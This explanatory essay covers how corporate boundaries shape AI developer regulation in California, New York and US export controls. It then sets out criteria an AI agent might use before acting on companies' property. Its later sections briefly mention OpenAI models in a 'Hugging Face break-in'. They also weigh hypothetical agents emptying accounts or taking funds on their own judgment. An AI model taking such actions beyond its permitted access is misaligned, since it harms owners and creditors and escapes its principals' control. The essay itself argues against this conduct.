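A legislature that regulates AI developers has to decide which companies count as one developer. An AI agent that deals with companies must identify whose permission it needs before it moves money, logs in to a website or changes a work schedule. Rules for these two purposes can reasonably use different company boundaries.

### Regulating developers instead of models

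SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have regulated AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such laws should cover large developers instead. They think the amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it could beat many larger models at coding because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. The amount is also hard to measure, because it isn't obvious whether to include, for example, a failed training run or the computing used to generate artificial training data.

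Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a spy steal a training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or connect a capable agent to a weaker model that contains knowledge of how to make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates as whole institutions because a lapse in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulation, by contrast, can concentrate on the product because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory.

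They also doubt that lawmakers should rely mainly on regulating how people use AI. Under a 2025 Texas bill, for example, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment of the site's algorithm.

Their sample law would cover any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A high threshold would exempt start-ups and let officials focus on a few firms.

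A developer could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this, including veil piercing, the pooling of companies in bankruptcy, the integrated-enterprise test in employment law and common-control tests in banking. They add that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt at evasion would be obvious.

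If a developer split $1.8 billion of research equally between two sister companies, neither "entity" would meet the sample trigger. The split would probably be obvious, but that wouldn't make it illegal. Veil piercing usually requires some abuse, and the bankruptcy and employment doctrines were made for other problems. The Supreme Court's decision about the Dewberry companies suggests that American judges won't add sister companies together unless a statute requires it. The banking tests are a better model because they specify in advance which other companies count.

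Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried that dangerous abilities will spread to developers far too small to meet any such threshold. They admit they have no very good answer.

### Counting affiliates in California and New York

California's SB 53, which replaced the vetoed bill in 2025, does combine the revenue of affiliated companies. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, an affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through intermediaries. A "frontier developer" has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

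Suppose a holding company owns two companies. One trains a model above the computing threshold and earned $20 million last year. The other sells apps built on the model and earned $900 million. Together they earned $920 million, so the training company is a large frontier developer. Now suppose the training company belongs to its founders instead, but still sells only to the app company. It has $20 million in revenue and no affiliates, so it isn't a large frontier developer, even though the model and its users are the same.

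The difference matters because smaller frontier developers have much lighter duties. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, they must report serious safety incidents within 15 days and publish basic facts about each model they release, such as its intended uses. Only large developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

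Officials might argue that the app company controls its supplier. SB 53 doesn't define control, so the argument has some chance. It would be fairly strong if the contract let the app company decide what the supplier trains next, but weak if the app company could only stop buying.

SB 53's computing threshold may also have a gap, because the law adds up affiliates' revenue but not their computing. Suppose one company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and a sister company uses another 6 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, yet on a literal reading neither company "has used" enough to be a frontier developer. A court might avoid this result, since the statute counts earlier training toward a model's total.

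*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a definition of "developer" that would close the gap, because it can include several legal entities in formal partnership. It would cover a company that publishes a half-trained model so that its partner can download it free and finish training it. It wouldn't cover two companies that did the same on an informal understanding, which would be hard to prove anyway.

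New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments replaced a computing-based definition of large developers with California's $500 million threshold. The two laws also define an affiliate the same way. But in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert". That could cover the sister companies that share a training run, and perhaps an independent training company that plans its models jointly with its only customer.

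New York will also require large developers to register. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, while one with a publicly traded parent must name only owners of 50 percent or more. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* adds that the state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. An official who sees that a holding company owns a developer can start looking for sister companies, but the developer doesn't have to list them, and a company that considers itself too small won't file at all. The act also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, which it could presumably use to explain what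 counts as control.

Both states measure size by revenue, which misses some developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan would include. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no revenue isn't large under either law, though it can afford to train a very powerful model. Revenue is easier to check than research spending, because research spending depends on what accountants include. Casper and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million to develop its V3 model, but left out the cost of the more powerful model whose answers helped train it. A law could avoid both problems by covering any developer that exceeds either a revenue threshold or a research spending threshold.

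### Ownership tests in export control

American export law has tried two other ways of deciding which companies belong together. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license to buy many American goods. A listing traditionally covered a company's branches but not subsidiaries that were "legally distinct" from it, so a listed company could register a new company abroad and buy through it until officials noticed and listed the new company too.

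In September 2025 the bureau issued the Affiliates Rule (Federal Register, 2025), which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a chip buyer and another owns 25 percent, the restrictions apply. If listed companies own 49 percent in total, the restrictions don't apply automatically, but the bureau told exporters to treat a large minority stake or a shared board member as a warning sign and investigate.

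A percentage is easier to apply than California's control test, but also easier to avoid by staying just below it. Someone with 49 percent of the votes can often run a company if thousands of small investors hold the rest. The warning signs partly fix this, but they leave exporters with less certainty. Exporters also have to trace a customer's owners, sometimes in countries with poor records, instead of just checking its name against a list, and they can be liable even for an honest mistake.

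As of December 2026, the rule isn't in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year in November 2025, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through January 10, 2027. A new subsidiary can therefore again escape the Entity List until officials name it.

A newer rule for advanced chips depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a license to supply these chips to a data center if they know it will provide a lot of computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule treats a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary as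 Chinese, whether or not the subsidiary is on a list. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Chinese companies' Singapore subsidiaries are a problem for American officials. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which export law allowed. It compares the Chinese companies to spyware companies such as the Israeli firm QuaDream, which set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports. The Atlantic Council recommends tracking founders and officers as well as companies, because the same people often reappear under a new company name. Tracking people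 would also help with a weakness of the parent test. If a Beijing investor personally owns a Singapore company, that company has no parent company, although the chip rule does require checks for Chinese ownership or control.

### Models that never leave the company

Regulators also use a company's boundary to decide when duties begin. Under California and New York law, a model is deployed when its developer makes it available to a third party, and the developer must then publish a report. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that this approach suits products better than models a company keeps for its own use. Internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access, for instance to the company's code or the computers that train the next model.

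They find three gaps. One is that it may be unclear whether a law covers internal use. California and New York require large developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define the word. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban the release of a model whose developer hadn't complied, but that ban wouldn't affect a developer that never releases the model. European law probably covers most internal models, since it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use.

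Checking models only at set times leaves another gap. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further and give it new tools every day in February. By March the model could be much more capable. But the company decides which changes are big enough to report, and no single day's change may have seemed important.

The last gap is that officials can't see what happens with models used only inside a company. A public model attracts complaints, news stories and outside researchers, while an internal one may attract no attention until something goes wrong. California and New York require regular confidential summaries of internal risks, but not the test results behind them. New York's register will list developers but not the models they run internally.

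Corporate groups make the boundary even less clear. The definitions in the two state laws don't specify whether a sister company is a third party if the training company supplies its model only to that sister. The group could argue that it is one firm, so it hasn't deployed anything and owes no public report. The independent training company clearly deploys its model when it sells to the app company, but it is too small to owe the summaries of internal risks. Lawmakers could settle the question for groups by stating whether an affiliate counts as a third party.

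Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would partly solve these problems. It could require a large developer to disclose regularly any major new abilities it has found in any model it is training, storing or deploying, so nobody would need to decide when deployment began. But officials would still depend on the developer's own account, whereas nuclear regulators, as Kwon and Casper point out, have inspectors on site. California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits when they narrowed SB 53.

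### Four criteria for an AI's own conduct

An AI agent may have only seconds to decide whether an action would intrude on a company, and it usually sees few of the facts that a court would. It could treat every registered company as separate and ask before touching its property, defer to whoever controls the property in practice, look for consent from someone with authority to give it, or consider whether the action would hurt anyone.

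The criteria give different answers in these five cases:

- Subsidiary: a holding company tells its agent to move £30,000 from its baking company to its boat-hire company, although the baking company can't otherwise pay the flour mill.
- Franchisee: a burger chain tells its agent to use the chain's scheduling software to cancel a franchisee's night shift.
- Fraudulent shell: a company has taken deposits for ovens it will never deliver, and its only director tells an agent to send the money to another company he owns.
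- Customer's account: a customer tells an agent to log in to a shop's website and buy paper towels, but the shop has told the agent's developer to stay away.
- Memberless LLC: someone tells an agent to withdraw £35,000 left in a software-run company that has no members, staff or debts.

| | Registered entity | Control of assets | Authorized consent | Effects on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary | ask the baking company | go ahead | go ahead if its director agrees | refuse |
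| Franchisee | ask the franchisee | unclear | ask, unless the contract already allows it | depends on the workers' pay and hours |
| Fraudulent shell | go ahead | go ahead | go ahead | refuse |
| Customer's account | unclear | stay out | unclear | probably go ahead |
| Memberless LLC | stay out | unclear | stay out | probably go ahead |

Some of the answers are unclear for reasons specific to the case. The burger chain controls the software, but the franchisee controls the restaurant's payroll. The companies register shows that the shop is separate from its customer, but not which of them may let an agent into the account. The customer has consented and the shop has refused, and *Amazon v. Perplexity* did not resolve that conflict. The memberless company has nobody who could consent, so a strict consent rule would leave the money there indefinitely.

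No column looks right in every row. The agent should refuse to empty the baking company and refuse to help the swindler, and only the effects criterion clearly leads it to refuse both. But that criterion might let the agent take the memberless company's money, because the agent can't think of anyone who would miss it.

### Certainty and evasion

Registration offers the most certainty, because an agent can look up a company almost instantly. It is also the easiest criterion to manipulate, because a person who wants an agent to ignore a creditor can form a new company and ask again.

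Control is harder to disguise, since an owner who wants to appear separate from a company may have to give up some real power over it. But the evidence is often in shareholder agreements and loan contracts that the agent can't read. Control can also justify too much. The holding company controls the baking company, which is why the baking company's creditors need protection from the holding company.

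A rule based on consent is fairly certain when a company has a written record of who may approve what. An intruder can still get around the rule by using a stolen password or persuading a junior employee to click a button. The rule fails completely when the authorized person is the wrongdoer, as in the shell company example.

Effects are the criterion that paperwork changes least, because renaming a company doesn't pay the mill it owes. But an agent has to predict those effects, and someone could deceive it by lying about who will be harmed. Applied broadly, the criterion would even forbid ordinary competition, since the staff of an old bakery can lose their jobs when a good new one opens.

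Researchers could use a simulation to measure how certain a criterion is and how easily owners could evade it. They could have many agents apply the criterion to the same case and record how often the agents agree. They could then change only the paperwork, for example by dividing the bakery into four companies while the same people do the same work, and count how many answers change. If the answers changed often and in the owner's favor, owners could easily evade the criterion.

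### Telling an AI to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, should serve the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. They think programmers don't need to translate a few laws into computer code, as earlier writers mostly imagined, because models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. They would impose legal duties directly on AI agents, a change they compare to the invention of corporate personhood.

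A law-following agent wouldn't need a single boundary for all purposes, since the law already has separate rules for debts, hacking and employment. It would refuse to help the swindler, and it should at least question the transfer that leaves the mill unpaid, because courts can reverse such transfers. The proposal would also give agents duties of their own. The Hugging Face break-in may not have been anyone's crime, but the OpenAI models themselves would have had a duty to stay out.

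The law won't settle every case in the table. Judges disagree about customers' accounts, and the American test for who employs a franchisee's workers keeps changing. O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with core criminal and constitutional law, so the duties they would impose may not include following the terms of service on a shop's website. An agent that only obeyed the law would also help an owner put each van in a separate company before anyone had an accident, since that is legal. The proposal therefore sets a minimum, and developers or customers might reasonably want their agents to do more.

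### Combining the criteria

The most promising combination of rules for an agent's own conduct starts with registered companies and authorized consent. The agent looks up which companies its action would affect and gets permission from someone authorized to speak for each one. This handles the franchisee reasonably well, because the burger chain has to ask the franchisee or point to a clause in their contract.

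The combination still fails when one person can sign for both companies. The holding company's owner can also sign for the baking company, so her second signature adds no protection. When the agent sees common control, it should check whether the transfer would leave someone with an existing claim unpaid. This check takes some extra investigation, but it protects the mill and still allows ordinary transfers within a financially healthy group.

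The shell company is a case where an agent needs to check the effects of its actions, but it should use that check only as a reason to refuse. It may refuse to send the deposits abroad, and it may warn the bank. It shouldn't break into the shell's account and return the money, even if it is fairly sure who the victims are. The money may then be gone before the police act. But an agent that takes property whenever it predicts a better result is dangerous when it predicts wrongly, and a thief could invent victims to trigger it. If the check covers only existing claims, safety and fraud, agents also remain free to help one business compete with another.

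The customer's account needs a rule about disclosure as well as consent. The agent could identify itself, enter with the customer's authority and leave if the shop blocks it. The shop could still exclude agents, and its customers could see this and shop elsewhere. A dominant shop might block rival agents just to protect its advertising, but competition authorities can deal with that better than an agent that hides its identity.

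In the memberless company, the agent should leave the money alone and report it to the state. The company's registration is reason enough not to touch the money, even if the agent finds nobody who would be hurt, because the agent may have missed a creditor.

Laws for developers need a different mix of rules, since their main problem is companies that split up. Legislators could presume that companies with at least 50 percent common ownership are one developer unless they prove otherwise, much as European competition law presumes that a parent directs a subsidiary it wholly owns. A control test could cover smaller stakes, and a clause about joint training could cover partners with no common owner. The joint training clause would probably also cover some small suppliers that merely have one big customer. Legislators could exempt them by requiring evidence that the two companies plan the training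 together, though officials would then have to read the contracts.
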